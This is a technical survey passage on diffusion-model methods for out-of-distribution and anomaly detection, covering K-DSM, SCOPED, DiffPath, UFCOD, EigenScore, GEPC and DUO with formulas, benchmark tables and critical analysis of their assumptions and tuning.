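Livernoche, Zan and Rabbany (2026), in *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection*, dispute the need for several noise levels. They tested detectors on the 57 datasets of ADBench, training only on normal examples. A network trained at one noise level, with a large score norm indicating an anomaly, had an average area under the precision–recall curve (a measure close to average precision) of 0.584. MSMA reached 0.550 with the same type of network. They conclude that earlier single-level detectors did badly partly because of weak architectures.

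Their full method, K-DSM, raises the average to 0.627, the best of 14 methods. It still trains at one overall setting but gives each column of the table its own noise strength:

σ_j = 0.5 · [1 + 0.33 · (κ_j − 3)], kept between 0.1 and 2

The kurtosis κ measures how heavy a column's tails are, and is 3 for a Gaussian. A column with κ = 6 gets noise of about 1.0, and one with κ = 2 gets about 0.34. The extra noise exposes the network to the sparse outer range of heavy-tailed columns, where anomalies are likely to lie. The rule also makes the base noise level matter less, whereas the plain single-level detector does much worse if the noise is too weak or too strong. Livernoche and colleagues chose the factor 0.33 from tests on the same benchmark, but a wide range of values gave similar results.

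K-DSM depends on clean training data. When the training set contained anomalies, the network learned to give them small score norms too, and K-DSM's average fell to 0.188, below a nearest-neighbour method's 0.239. Livernoche and colleagues raised K-DSM's average to 0.343 by skipping the 20% of each training batch with the largest score norms, as measured by a slowly updated copy of the network.

This evidence does not carry over directly to images, because one-sided tests tend to work better on tabular data, as Kim and colleagues found for likelihood tests.

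Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, give direct evidence that the best level for images varies. Their detector divides the squared score norm by the curvature of the log-density, since the two have the same average over familiar data:

T(x) = ‖s(x)‖² / (−Tr ∇s(x))

T is close to 1 for typical points of a Gaussian. It is about 0.25 for the unfamiliar points in the two-Gaussian example, so a two-sided test detects them. Barkley and colleagues applied the detector to images with a diffusion model trained on CelebA. At noise level 200 of 1,000, it scored 0.964 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN but 0.280 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA. At level 300, the scores were 0.774 and 0.867. Some of this instability may come from a correction that reverses the sign of T for some images. Level 300 had the best average score over nine dataset pairs, at 0.884, and combining it with level 1 raised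 the average only to 0.892. MSMA averaged 0.928 on the same pairs with ten levels, but it used a separate model for each familiar dataset.

A fixed noise level may work better on learned features than on pixels. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, chose one level by testing SVHN against CelebA and reused it for other image and text datasets. A broad range of levels around it also worked well. For time series, *FirstDiff* (2026) uses only the noise predicted at the first denoising step and compares it with the predictions for normal data.

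## One diffusion model for many datasets

MSMA and most of the other detectors need a separate diffusion model for each familiar dataset. DiffPath, which Heng and colleagues proposed after showing that diffusion likelihoods fail, uses a single trained model for every dataset, even those the model has never seen. The model turns each image into a few numbers, and the detector checks whether those numbers are typical of familiar images. "Familiar" therefore refers to a set of reference images rather than the model's training data, a distinction that *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit.

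### Speed and curvature of the path

The path that the probability-flow ODE takes from image to noise is easiest to describe after undoing the shrinking that the noising process applies to the image. With x̄ = x_t/√ᾱ_t for the rescaled image and γ = √((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t) for the noise strength on the same scale, the ODE becomes

dx̄/dγ = ε_θ(x_t, t)

The predicted noise is thus the velocity of the path. Its length gives the rate of change, and the amount by which it changes from one step to the next gives what Heng and colleagues call the curvature. The detector works as follows:

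1. Follow the path from the image towards noise in ten steps, each of which adds (γ_next − γ) · ε_θ to x̄.
2. Record the predicted noise at every step, and the change between neighbouring steps divided by the time between them.
3. Square one of these quantities, add it up over all pixels and steps, and take the square root.
4. Do the same for the familiar training images, fit a density model to the results, and flag a new image if its value is improbable.

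This takes ten runs of the network, one after another. The runs take about a hundredth of a second per 32 × 32 image on one graphics card processing 256 images at once.

Heng and colleagues call the curvature measure a simplification because it keeps only the time term of the full derivative. But it compares predictions made at two points on the path, so their difference also includes the effect of the image's movement.

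With a model trained on ImageNet, the rate of change scored 0.856 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and the curvature scored 0.965, compared with 0.091 for the likelihood. Part of this gain comes from the density model in the last step, which makes the test two-sided. A two-sided likelihood test would reach about 0.83, by the earlier estimate. The rate of change is only slightly better, but it does not need a model trained on CIFAR-10.

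### An image and its negative

If pixel values run from −1 to 1, reversing every sign turns an image into its negative. The negative's path mirrors the original's and has the same speed and curvature, because both are measured as lengths, which ignore signs. DiffPath with curvature alone scored exactly 0.500 with CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar images and their negatives as the unfamiliar ones.

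The six-number version, DiffPath-6D, adds up the first, second and third powers of the predicted noise over all pixels and steps, and does the same for the changes between steps. If three predicted values are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, the sums of their powers are 0.4, 0.30 and 0.118. For the negative image they are −0.4, 0.30 and −0.118, so the first and third sums distinguish the two images. DiffPath-6D scored 0.994 on this test.

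DiffPath scores the six numbers with a Gaussian mixture fitted to familiar images. Heng and colleagues chose the mixture's settings by trying several numbers and shapes of clusters. Barkley and colleagues say that DiffPath's settings were tuned on the OOD benchmarks themselves, which would make its results somewhat optimistic.

Using six numbers raised the average score over the twelve dataset pairs used for the likelihood from 0.806 to 0.850 with an ImageNet model and from 0.822 to 0.931 with a CelebA model. However, the ImageNet model's score for CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell from 0.965 to 0.856.

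*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof by Zhang and colleagues that every single-number detector fails against some unfamiliar distribution. It shows that there are always at least two such distributions, which the detector can't distinguish from the familiar data or from each other. The same construction works for six numbers, because an image has thousands of values. Adding numbers removes particular failures, such as the one with negatives, but the detector will still fail against some distributions.

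### What the theorem shows

Heng and colleagues motivate the use of score norms with a theorem about two distributions of images, φ_0 and ψ_0. Let φ_t and ψ_t be the same distributions after noising up to time t. The KL divergence between the originals is then

KL(φ_0‖ψ_0) = ½ ∫ g(t)² · E‖∇log φ_t − ∇log ψ_t‖² dt + KL(φ_T‖ψ_T)

where g(t)² is the rate at which the process adds noise, and the average runs over samples from φ_t. (The paper writes the theorem in terms of predicted noise and prints a slightly wrong weight.) The last term is practically zero, because both distributions end as the same Gaussian noise. Two different datasets must therefore have different scores somewhere along the way.

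The theorem supports DiffPath less than it appears to. It compares two true score fields at the same points, while DiffPath evaluates one learned field on images from both datasets. DiffPath also measures the length of each score separately, whereas the theorem concerns the length of the difference between two scores, which can be large even when the scores are equally long, because they can point in opposite directions.

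A variation on an example from Heng and colleagues makes the gap concrete. Let two datasets have 3,072 independent Gaussian values with variance 1, centred on 0 for dataset A and on 0.3 for dataset B. If each dataset had its own perfect model, an image's score would depend only on its distance from its own dataset's centre. The score norms would have the same distribution in both datasets, however large the KL divergence. (The original example does find a difference, but it measures the speed of the shrinking image x_t instead of the predicted noise that the detector uses.)

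If we use A's model for both, the squared score length averages 3,072 for A and 3,072 × 1.09 = 3,348 for B, with a standard deviation of about 80. A two-sided detector would reach an AUROC of about 0.98. The method works in this example because A and B share one model, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

A third model, centred on 0.15, would be equally far from both datasets, so the score norms would match again and a detector based on them would do no better than guessing. The sum of first powers would still separate the datasets, because it would usually be negative for one and positive for the other. So whether a reused model can detect a difference depends on where its training data lie relative to the two datasets.

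### How much the training data matter

Heng and colleagues ran DiffPath-6D with models trained on four different datasets, and with an untrained network.

| Model trained on | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CelebA | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | SVHN against CIFAR-10 | CelebA against CIFAR-10 | Average of twelve pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.939 | 0.484 | 0.604 | 0.961 | 0.719 | 0.853 |
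| SVHN | 0.742 | 0.482 | 0.579 | 0.991 | 0.706 | 0.838 |
| CelebA | 0.910 | 0.897 | 0.590 | 0.939 | 0.998 | 0.931 |
| ImageNet | 0.856 | 0.502 | 0.580 | 0.943 | 0.807 | 0.850 |
| Nothing | 0.338 | 0.426 | 0.538 | 0.665 | 0.577 | 0.501 |

The CelebA model's average of 0.931 is close to MSMA's 0.945, but CelebA appears in six of the benchmark's twelve pairs. On the six pairs without CelebA, the model averages 0.883, and the other three trained models average between 0.857 and 0.888. Its lead therefore comes entirely from pairs that include its training data. When the familiar and unfamiliar data are both new to the model, the ImageNet result of 0.850 is the better guide.

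The untrained network averages 0.501, so the detector depends on what the model has learned. But the untrained network's scores on individual pairs range from 0.310 to 0.693, which means even random weights respond to some differences between datasets.

Using more steps follows the path more accurately but doesn't improve detection. With the CelebA model, the average score was 0.929 with five steps, 0.931 with ten and 0.910 with fifty. For SVHN against CIFAR-10, the score fell from 0.955 with five steps to 0.853 with fifty. If the detector worked by measuring the path's true curvature, smaller steps should have helped.

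All four trained models score about 0.6 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, including the one trained on CIFAR-10. In a related test, where the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, DiffPath averaged 0.607 and a nearest-neighbour detector using a trained classifier's features averaged 0.907. DiffPath scored 0.845 when TinyImageNet was the familiar dataset and two collections of similar photographs were the unfamiliar ones, compared with 0.818 for the best of four classifier-based methods. DiffPath's model in this test had been trained on ImageNet, the source of TinyImageNet's images.

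### The resizing artefact

Reusing a model means resizing every image to the model's input size, which is 64 × 64 pixels for the ImageNet model. CIFAR-10 images are 32 × 32, and enlarging them blurs them because the new pixels are averages of their neighbours. CelebA photographs are larger than 64 × 64 and stay sharp when shrunk. A detector can then separate the two datasets by blur rather than content.

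Heng and colleagues measured how much this matters. In the corrected procedure, they shrank the larger images to the size of the smaller ones, then enlarged both to 64 × 64.

| Familiar against unfamiliar | Only one dataset enlarged | Both enlarged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.999 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10 against Textures | 0.999 | 0.841 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.807 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-100 | 0.998 | 0.843 |
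| SVHN against CelebA | 1.000 | 0.964 |

For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the almost perfect result came entirely from the blur. The correction lowered the average over the twelve pairs from 0.942 to 0.850. Without it, a model trained on none of the datasets would have appeared to match MSMA.

The correction may not remove every effect of image processing. CIFAR-10 images were already small, but the experimenters shrank the CelebA photographs themselves, and different shrinking methods leave different fine detail. This could also affect the CelebA model, which works at 32 × 32 and does not enlarge images. Shrinking CelebA in several ways and comparing the scores would test for this effect.

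### Weighting the noise errors

Abdi, Valiuddin and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Image Anomaly Detection Using Generative Foundation Models*, treat a single trained diffusion model as a foundation model, a network that can be reused for many tasks. Their detector, DiffPathV2, replaces the predicted noise used in DiffPath with the squared error of that prediction. No random noise enters a deterministic path, so the "true" noise is presumably the amount that separates the current point from the original image. The detector multiplies each pixel's error by 1 − SSIM, where SSIM measures the structural similarity between the image and the summed noise predictions. It then computes six numbers as DiffPath does.

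DiffPathV2 averaged 0.949 with a model trained on CelebA, slightly above DiffPath's 0.931, but only 0.760 with one trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it scored 0.994 with the CelebA model and 0.001 with the ImageNet model. It therefore separated these two very similar datasets almost perfectly with either model, but ranked them the wrong way round with the ImageNet model.

This result seems more likely to come from some difference in how the code processed the two datasets than from the objects in the pictures. Abdi and colleagues also ran a likelihood-based method on the same models, and it scored 1.000 on this pair with the ImageNet model and 0.000 with the CelebA model. Other measurements of diffusion likelihoods on this pair are all close to 0.52. For DiffPathV2, the SSIM weighting must be involved, since the errors alone scored 0.527 with the CelebA model, though they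 averaged 0.930 over all pairs.

### A hundred reference images

DiffPath reuses the diffusion model but fits its density to the familiar dataset's full training set. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry over Density*, reduced this requirement to between 80 and 150 unlabelled images. Their detector, UFCOD, adds the same noise pattern to an image at ten strengths instead of following a path. It records two numbers, the total squared length of the predicted noise and the total squared change between neighbouring strengths. If d_i is the distance from a new image's pair of numbers to that of reference image i, the detector score is

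s = −T · log Σ_i exp(−d_i/T), with T = 0.5

This behaves like the distance to the nearest reference image, but nearby references also contribute, so a single odd one has less influence.

UFCOD averaged 0.937 on the twelve pairs with a CelebA model. It scored 0.951 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, 0.973 for the reverse and 0.547 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper's text gives 0.881 and 0.904 for the two pairs of CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

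The method also used more data than the number of reference images suggests, because Li and colleagues selected the references from a larger pool to cover the range of the familiar data. Someone with only a hundred images would have to use whatever they had. That should make little difference, since random selection lowered the average in one comparison only from 0.878 to 0.868.

UFCOD uses only squares because they worked better than DiffPath's six numbers in tests by Li and colleagues, averaging 0.908 against 0.874. But without odd powers, it would probably fail to distinguish photographs from their negatives.

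In Li and colleagues' measurements with the CelebA model, the first number averages 5.62 for CelebA, 4.21 for CIFAR-10 and 3.87 for SVHN, so it is highest for the model's own training data. These results don't support their argument that unfamiliar images should have higher values of both numbers because the model's predictions become larger and more erratic on them. The detector can still work because it measures distance from the references in any direction.

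### Reuse in medical imaging

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), Abdi, Caetano and colleagues applied the idea to medical images, using five steps along the path. Their tasks included detecting kinds of blood cell missing from the familiar data, and detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays when the familiar images were healthy.

| Model trained on | Blood cells | Chest X-rays |
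|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.597 | 0.456 |
| Blood cells | 0.886 | 0.738 |
| Tissue slides | 0.896 | 0.868 |
| Several colour medical datasets | 0.775 | – |
| Several greyscale medical datasets | – | 0.597 |

The ImageNet model does badly on both tasks, so one diffusion model can't serve every purpose. Within medicine, training on a single collection of about 90,000 tissue images worked best, and training on a mix of many kinds of medical image did worse. Abdi and colleagues suggest that mixed training data reduce the differences in curvature that the detector relies on.

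They also tested when it is worth training a new model. On blood cells, the reused tissue model beat models trained on fewer than about 10,000 blood-cell images, and those trained on more images came close to its performance. Reuse is therefore most useful to a hospital with few images of its own. The reused model took 55 milliseconds per image, compared with 940 for a reconstruction method that ran its network 100 times.

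### Reading the network's internal features

A reused model can provide measurements other than its path. *GEPC* (2026) checks whether the predicted noise flips or rotates when the image does. If the network has learned these symmetries, its predictions should follow them on familiar data but may not on unfamiliar data. With a CelebA model and eight runs per image, the method averaged 0.910.

Rouzoumka and colleagues argue that the network's output is the wrong place to look. Their detector, CFS, adds a little noise to the image, runs the network once and reads the activity of two internal layers. It takes the mean and standard deviation of each channel over the image, and measures how far these lie from the values usual for reference images:

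S(x) = average over j of (z_j − μ_j)² / v_j

Here z_j is one of the channel statistics, and μ_j and v_j are its mean and variance over the references. The detector uses layers whose features vary a lot between images but little between draws of noise on the same image, so choosing them requires no unfamiliar data.

CFS averaged 0.935 with a CelebA model and 0.962 with an ImageNet model, whereas DiffPath did worse with the ImageNet model. A broadly trained network may learn features that separate many kinds of image even though its predicted noise differs little between them. With matched settings and the same CelebA model, CFS averaged 0.908, MSMA 0.881 and DiffPath 0.829, so a model can be reused without measuring the path. However, CFS needs access to the network's internal layers, and the layers it uses have to be chosen again for each new architecture.

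## Posterior covariance and feature sensitivity

Most of the detectors described so far run a diffusion network on an input and measure the size or accuracy of its output. Four detectors published between October 2025 and November 2026 instead measure how the output changes when the input changes. EigenScore, SCOPED and DUO make tiny changes to the pixels, while GEPC flips, rotates or shifts the whole image.

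### The spread of compatible clean images

Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. A face under heavy noise might be smiling or serious. An ideal denoiser returns the average of these clean images, weighted by their plausibility, and the posterior covariance describes how they vary around that average. Its eigenvectors are the directions in which the images differ, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. For the face, moving along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue might turn a smile into a straight mouth.

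An identity that Koichi Miyasawa published in 1961 makes it possible to get this covariance from the denoiser alone. If D is the ideal denoiser and x_t = x + σz is a clean image x with Gaussian noise of strength σ, then

Cov[x | x_t] = σ² · ∂D(x_t)/∂x_t

The matrix on the right is the Jacobian, which contains the derivative of each output pixel with respect to each input pixel. The identity follows from how the weights in the average change with x_t. The weight of a clean image x is proportional to p(x) · exp(−‖x_t − x‖²/2σ²), and the logarithm of this expression has gradient (x − x_t)/σ² with respect to x_t. As x_t changes, the average therefore shifts towards the images that gain weight, at a rate equal to the covariance divided by σ².

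Suppose a clean value is −1 or 1 with equal probability, σ is 2, and the noisy value is 0. The two possible clean values then have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the noisy value rises to 0.1, the clean value 1 becomes slightly more likely and the mean rises to 0.025. The denoiser's slope is therefore 0.25, and multiplying it by σ² = 4 gives the variance of 1. If only one clean value were possible, the mean would not change.

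### EigenScore

Shoushtari and colleagues use the largest eigenvalues of the posterior covariance as a detector score. The Jacobian of a 32 × 32 colour image has more than nine million entries, but they estimate its leading eigenvalues without computing it:

1. Add noise to the image and pick three random directions v.
2. Move the noisy image a small distance c each way along every direction, and compute the response [D(x_t + cv) − D(x_t − cv)]/2c.
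3. Replace the directions with the responses, rescaled to length 1 and made perpendicular to each other, and repeat. Directions with large eigenvalues grow fastest, so they soon dominate.
4. Multiply the length of each final response by σ² to get the eigenvalue.

This requires only ordinary runs of the network. The detector adds up the three eigenvalues, repeats the procedure for 20 draws of noise at several noise levels, and converts the result at each level to a Z-score. It flags an image with a high total as unfamiliar.

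The argument that unfamiliar images should have larger eigenvalues assumes that the denoising error is larger on unfamiliar data, which is false for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. It also treats that error as equal to the total posterior variance, which is true only on average over familiar data. In the earlier example of two Gaussians, with noise of variance 1, the denoiser halves every input. The posterior variance is therefore the same everywhere, although the average squared error is smaller on unfamiliar data. EigenScore would do no better than guessing.

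As an illustration, Shoushtari and colleagues denoised the same CelebA faces with one model trained on CelebA and another trained on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 model had larger leading eigenvalues. But a detector has to compare different images under one model, which this illustration does not do.

The experiments give better support than the theory. Shoushtari and colleagues chose the noise levels and averaging method separately for each dataset pair, using 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar validation images. Their results with the same settings for every pair are a better guide to unsupervised use.

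| Familiar against unfamiliar | Settings tuned for each pair | Same settings throughout |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.884 | 0.869 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.825 | 0.778 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.885 | 0.866 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.652 | 0.635 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.683 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-100 against CelebA | 0.700 | 0.448 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
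| CelebA against SVHN | 0.896 | 0.893 |
| Average of twelve pairs | 0.869 | 0.834 |

The score for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 hardly depends on the tuning. It is well above Projection Regret's 0.775 and the scores of about 0.6 that most other diffusion detectors get. Images in both datasets are originally 32 × 32, so resizing can't explain the score. It may be high because an unfamiliar object is compatible with several of the ten classes the model was trained on, which spreads out the possible clean images. The result for CIFAR-100 against CelebA does depend on tuning. The tuned version used levels 450 and 500, while the common settings used levels 100 to 300.

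With the common settings, the denoising error averaged 0.652 over the twelve pairs, so the eigenvalues contain information that the error lacks. Using only the largest eigenvalue did slightly better than using three, at 0.840. Increasing the number of noise levels from five to ten lowered the average from 0.834 to 0.808.

Shoushtari and colleagues attribute the decline to every eigenvalue approaching σ² as the noise grows. That limit can't be right, since the posterior variance for standard Gaussian data is σ²/(1 + σ²), which approaches 1. Javid and colleagues later proved, for mixtures of Gaussians, that the posterior covariance approaches the covariance of the familiar data. Their result still explains the decline, because a very noisy image carries little information about the clean one, so every input has nearly the same covariance.

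### SCOPED

The ratio of squared score norm to curvature that Barkley and colleagues use in SCOPED also depends on the posterior covariance. For an image with d values and noise added without shrinking it, the ratio is

T = ‖x_t − D(x_t)‖² / (dσ² − total posterior variance)

The numerator measures how much the denoiser changes the noisy image. The denominator is the average energy of the added noise minus the variance that remains after denoising.

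SCOPED can therefore detect differences that the covariance misses. In the two-Gaussian example with noise of variance 1, the posterior variance is the same everywhere, but T averages 1 for familiar data and 0.625 for unfamiliar data.

The total posterior variance depends on the trace of the Jacobian J, the sum of its diagonal entries. If v is a vector of independent random values with mean 0 and variance 1, then vᵀJv equals the trace on average, and one draw of v often gives an accurate enough estimate. Computing Jv takes about as long as one run of the network. SCOPED estimates the trace this way at noise levels 1 and 300, fits a density to the values of T for familiar images at each level, and uses whichever level makes the new image look more unusual.

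SCOPED did well on average over nine dataset pairs but scored only 0.477 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. That failure depends on the sign correction, which multiplies T by the sign of the sum of the score's components. Barkley and colleagues present the correction as resolving an ambiguity in T, but it may simply add information about brightness, because in a simple Gaussian model with equal variances this sign indicates whether the image is darker or brighter than average.

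The effect of the correction varies greatly:

| Noise levels | Familiar against unfamiliar | With correction | Without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 300 | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.468 | 0.863 |
| 1 and 200 | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.812 | 0.408 |
| 1 and 300 | CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.924 | 0.602 |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are so similar that such large swings between them are unlikely to reflect the content of the images. The 0.863 result is therefore weak evidence that SCOPED can separate the two datasets.

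Barkley and colleagues also tested SCOPED on records of simulated robots, with a separate diffusion model for each familiar set of records. In one suite of control tasks, it scored 1.000 in all ten comparisons, including four between controllers that had learned the same task from different random seeds. The detector is very sensitive, but it may flag differences that a user doesn't care about.

### GEPC

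If g is a flip, rotation or shift and s is the score, the symmetry test in *GEPC* (February 2026) computes

r_g(x_t) = g⁻¹ s(g x_t, t) − s(x_t, t)

To compute r_g for a flip, the detector flips the noisy image, computes its score, flips that score back and subtracts the ordinary score. The detector uses two flips, two rotations, two one-pixel shifts and the unchanged image. It divides the average squared size of r_g by the squared size of the ordinary score, and compares this ratio with its usual values for familiar images.

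If flipping images leaves the distribution of familiar images unchanged, that distribution's true score flips along with the image, so r_g is zero at every point, including where unfamiliar images lie. A perfect model of the distribution would therefore detect nothing. The detector depends on the network being less consistent under flips away from its training data, where training hardly constrains it.

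An example in *GEPC* has a similar limitation. It uses a Gaussian with centre μ and variance σ² in each dimension, and a transformation that reverses the sign of every value. The average squared score length doesn't depend on μ, but the squared size of r_g is 4‖μ‖²/σ⁴, so r_g can show whether the Gaussian is off-centre. However, this value is the same for every input, so although it can distinguish two models, it can't help a detector distinguish two inputs to the same model.

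With a CelebA model and 16 runs per image, GEPC averaged 0.908 over the nine pairs also used to test SCOPED. It scored at least 0.999 on each of the five pairs that include CelebA. On the other four, GEPC averaged 0.79 and SCOPED 0.81. GEPC scored 0.842 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.554 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

GEPC can also show where an image is unusual. On radar images of the sea, with a diffusion model trained on ordinary photographs, r_g was small over open water and largest around ships and their wakes. The transformations have to suit the data, and *GEPC* notes that performance may suffer on strongly oriented images.

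### Two sheets and the plane between them

Javid, Shoushtari and colleagues give a clearer argument for using the posterior covariance. In their example, the familiar data lie on two parallel sheets and the unfamiliar data on the plane midway between them. Both kinds vary in the same way along the sheets, so only their position across the gap distinguishes them.

Put the sheets at −1 and 1, so that unfamiliar points are at 0. Given a noisy position y, the ideal denoiser for the familiar data predicts

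f(y) = tanh(y/σ²)

and the posterior variance across the gap is 1 − f(y)². When the noise is strong, the denoiser can't tell which sheet a point came from and predicts a position near the middle. This is a poor answer for a familiar point but almost right for an unfamiliar one.

The squared error on an unfamiliar point is f(y)², since its true position is 0. Its error and posterior variance therefore add up to exactly 1, and the less certain the denoiser is, the smaller its error. The formulas give these averages for movement across the gap:

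| Noise strength σ | Squared error, familiar | Squared error, unfamiliar | Posterior variance, familiar | Posterior variance, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

The reconstruction error is lower for unfamiliar data than for familiar data at σ = 2, and higher at σ = 0.5. The posterior variance is higher for unfamiliar data at both noise levels. Javid and colleagues proved that the total variance keeps this order at every noise level between clean data and pure noise. The sum of the leading eigenvalues also does, if the variance across the gap can be large enough to be among them.

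The theorem guarantees the order of the two averages but not a large difference between them. At σ = 2 they are 0.83 and 0.80, and a detector using one noisy copy of each point would have an AUROC of only about 0.54. Averaging over enough copies would raise the AUROC to 1, because all points on the same sheet then get the same value. Real images differ from one another in many other ways, and in the experiments the average AUROC rose only from 0.897 with one draw of noise to 0.898 with three.

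The result also depends on where the unfamiliar data lie. The posterior variance is highest midway between the sheets and falls on either side, so a point at 3, well outside them, would have less variance than a familiar point and would be ranked as more familiar by covariance. Its reconstruction error would still show that it is unfamiliar, because the denoiser never predicts a position above 1 and the squared error is therefore at least 4. This is a good reason to use both measurements.

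### From covariance to feature sensitivity

DUO combines the reconstruction error with the sensitivity of an internal layer of the network. Javid and colleagues use an internal layer because later layers can weaken or cancel a response before it reaches the output. In the two-sheet example, they show that the output sensitivities of a nearly optimal denoiser can be in the wrong order even when those of an internal feature are in the right order.

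A feature's sensitivity can also help detect unfamiliar inputs when its value does not. Suppose familiar inputs x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and unfamiliar ones between 2 and 2.5. A feature equal to x on the familiar range and 2(x − 2) on the unfamiliar range takes values spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both cases. Its value is useless for detection, but its slope is 1 for familiar inputs and 2 for unfamiliar ones.

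To measure sensitivity, DUO takes these steps:

1. Add noise to the image.
2. Move the noisy image a distance of 0.1 each way along 32 random directions, and record how the layer's activity changes.
3. Collect the 32 responses in a matrix and add up its three largest squared singular values, which measure the strongest directions of response.
4. Repeat at three noise levels and combine the results as Z-scores.

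The detector also measures the ordinary squared denoising error at five noise levels, which brings the total to 197 runs of the network. If z_R is the standardized error and z_J the standardized sensitivity, the detector score is

S = γ · z_R + (1 − γ) · z_J

and a high value marks the image as unfamiliar.

### Choosing the settings from familiar data

DUO uses 500 familiar images to choose the layer, the noise levels and the weight γ. To choose the layer, it rotates the images by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, flips them vertically, and picks the layer whose sensitivity best separates the altered copies from the originals. The chosen layers were all in the middle part of the network, and their scores on this test ranged from 0.69 for the SVHN model to 0.87 for the CIFAR-10 model.

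DUO computes the sensitivity of the unaltered images at five weak to moderate noise levels and, at each level, divides the standard deviation by the mean. It keeps the three levels with the smallest ratios, since an unfamiliar image is easier to spot where familiar images vary little. GEPC uses the same rule to choose its noise levels.

The weight γ depends on how far the altered copies shift each measurement and how strongly the two measurements correlate on familiar images. It was 0.21 for CIFAR-10, 0.32 for CIFAR-100, 0.44 for SVHN and 0.51 for CelebA.

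Rotated images are a convenient but biased substitute for unfamiliar data. As with flipped images, an ideal denoiser's reconstruction error can't be lower on average for the rotated copies than for the originals. The procedure therefore can't reveal that the error is misleading on plainer images such as house numbers, and it may give the error too much weight.

### Results

The table shows what each measurement achieves alone and what DUO achieves with the chosen weights.

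| Familiar against unfamiliar | Reconstruction error | Sensitivity | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.827 | 0.800 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.524 | 0.633 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 against CelebA | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 |
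| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-100 | 0.994 | 0.866 | 0.994 |
| SVHN against CelebA | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.996 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.978 | 1.000 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 0.558 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Average | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 |

Sensitivity works well on all three pairs where SVHN is unfamiliar, including the two where the reconstruction error is strongly inverted. The reconstruction error works better when SVHN is familiar. DUO works in both directions between CIFAR-10 and SVHN with a single rule and no outside image network. The biased weights hurt performance for CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where adding the reconstruction error lowers the score from 0.899 to 0.839.

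In the same benchmark, EigenScore averaged 0.838. About two-thirds of DUO's lead comes from the three pairs where SVHN is the out-of-distribution dataset. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, DUO scored 0.876 and EigenScore 0.880, a difference too small to be meaningful when each test used only 500 images from each dataset.

DUO also did well on larger and more varied images. With a model trained on human faces at 256 × 256 pixels, it scored 0.999 against both animal faces and microscope images. With ImageNet as the familiar dataset, at 64 × 64 pixels, it scored 0.952 against SVHN and 0.813 against Textures.

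### Where CIFAR-100 is the familiar dataset

DUO remains weak when the familiar images come from CIFAR-100. It scores 0.657 against CIFAR-10 and 0.544 against CelebA, only a little better than guessing. This may be because posterior covariance helps when an unfamiliar image falls between groups of familiar ones, as in the two-sheet example, and training on a hundred classes leaves fewer gaps. The variety of classes in CIFAR-100 probably limited Projection Regret too. CIFAR-100 also contains photographs of men, women and children, so the faces in CelebA aren't completely new to the model.

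To test whether better settings would help, Javid and colleagues used some unfamiliar images to choose the layer and noise levels. The average rose from 0.897 to 0.920, and CIFAR-100 against CelebA rose to 0.769. They conclude that better selection could still improve the unsupervised detector. But for the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN models, the images used to choose the settings came from CelebA, and the average over the pairs where CelebA was not the unfamiliar dataset did not improve. CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 fell slightly, to 0.645. The experiment shows that the settings can be adapted to a known kind of unfamiliar image, which is much easier than finding settings that work for unknown kinds.

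## Diffusion likelihoods computed on learned features

A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gives higher likelihoods to SVHN house numbers than to the photographs. Likelihood may be a poor detector score, or the problem may come from computing it on pixels. Ding and colleagues tested the second possibility by replacing each image with features from a trained image network. When they fitted a diffusion model to the features of CIFAR-10 images, SVHN images tended to get lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, as they should.

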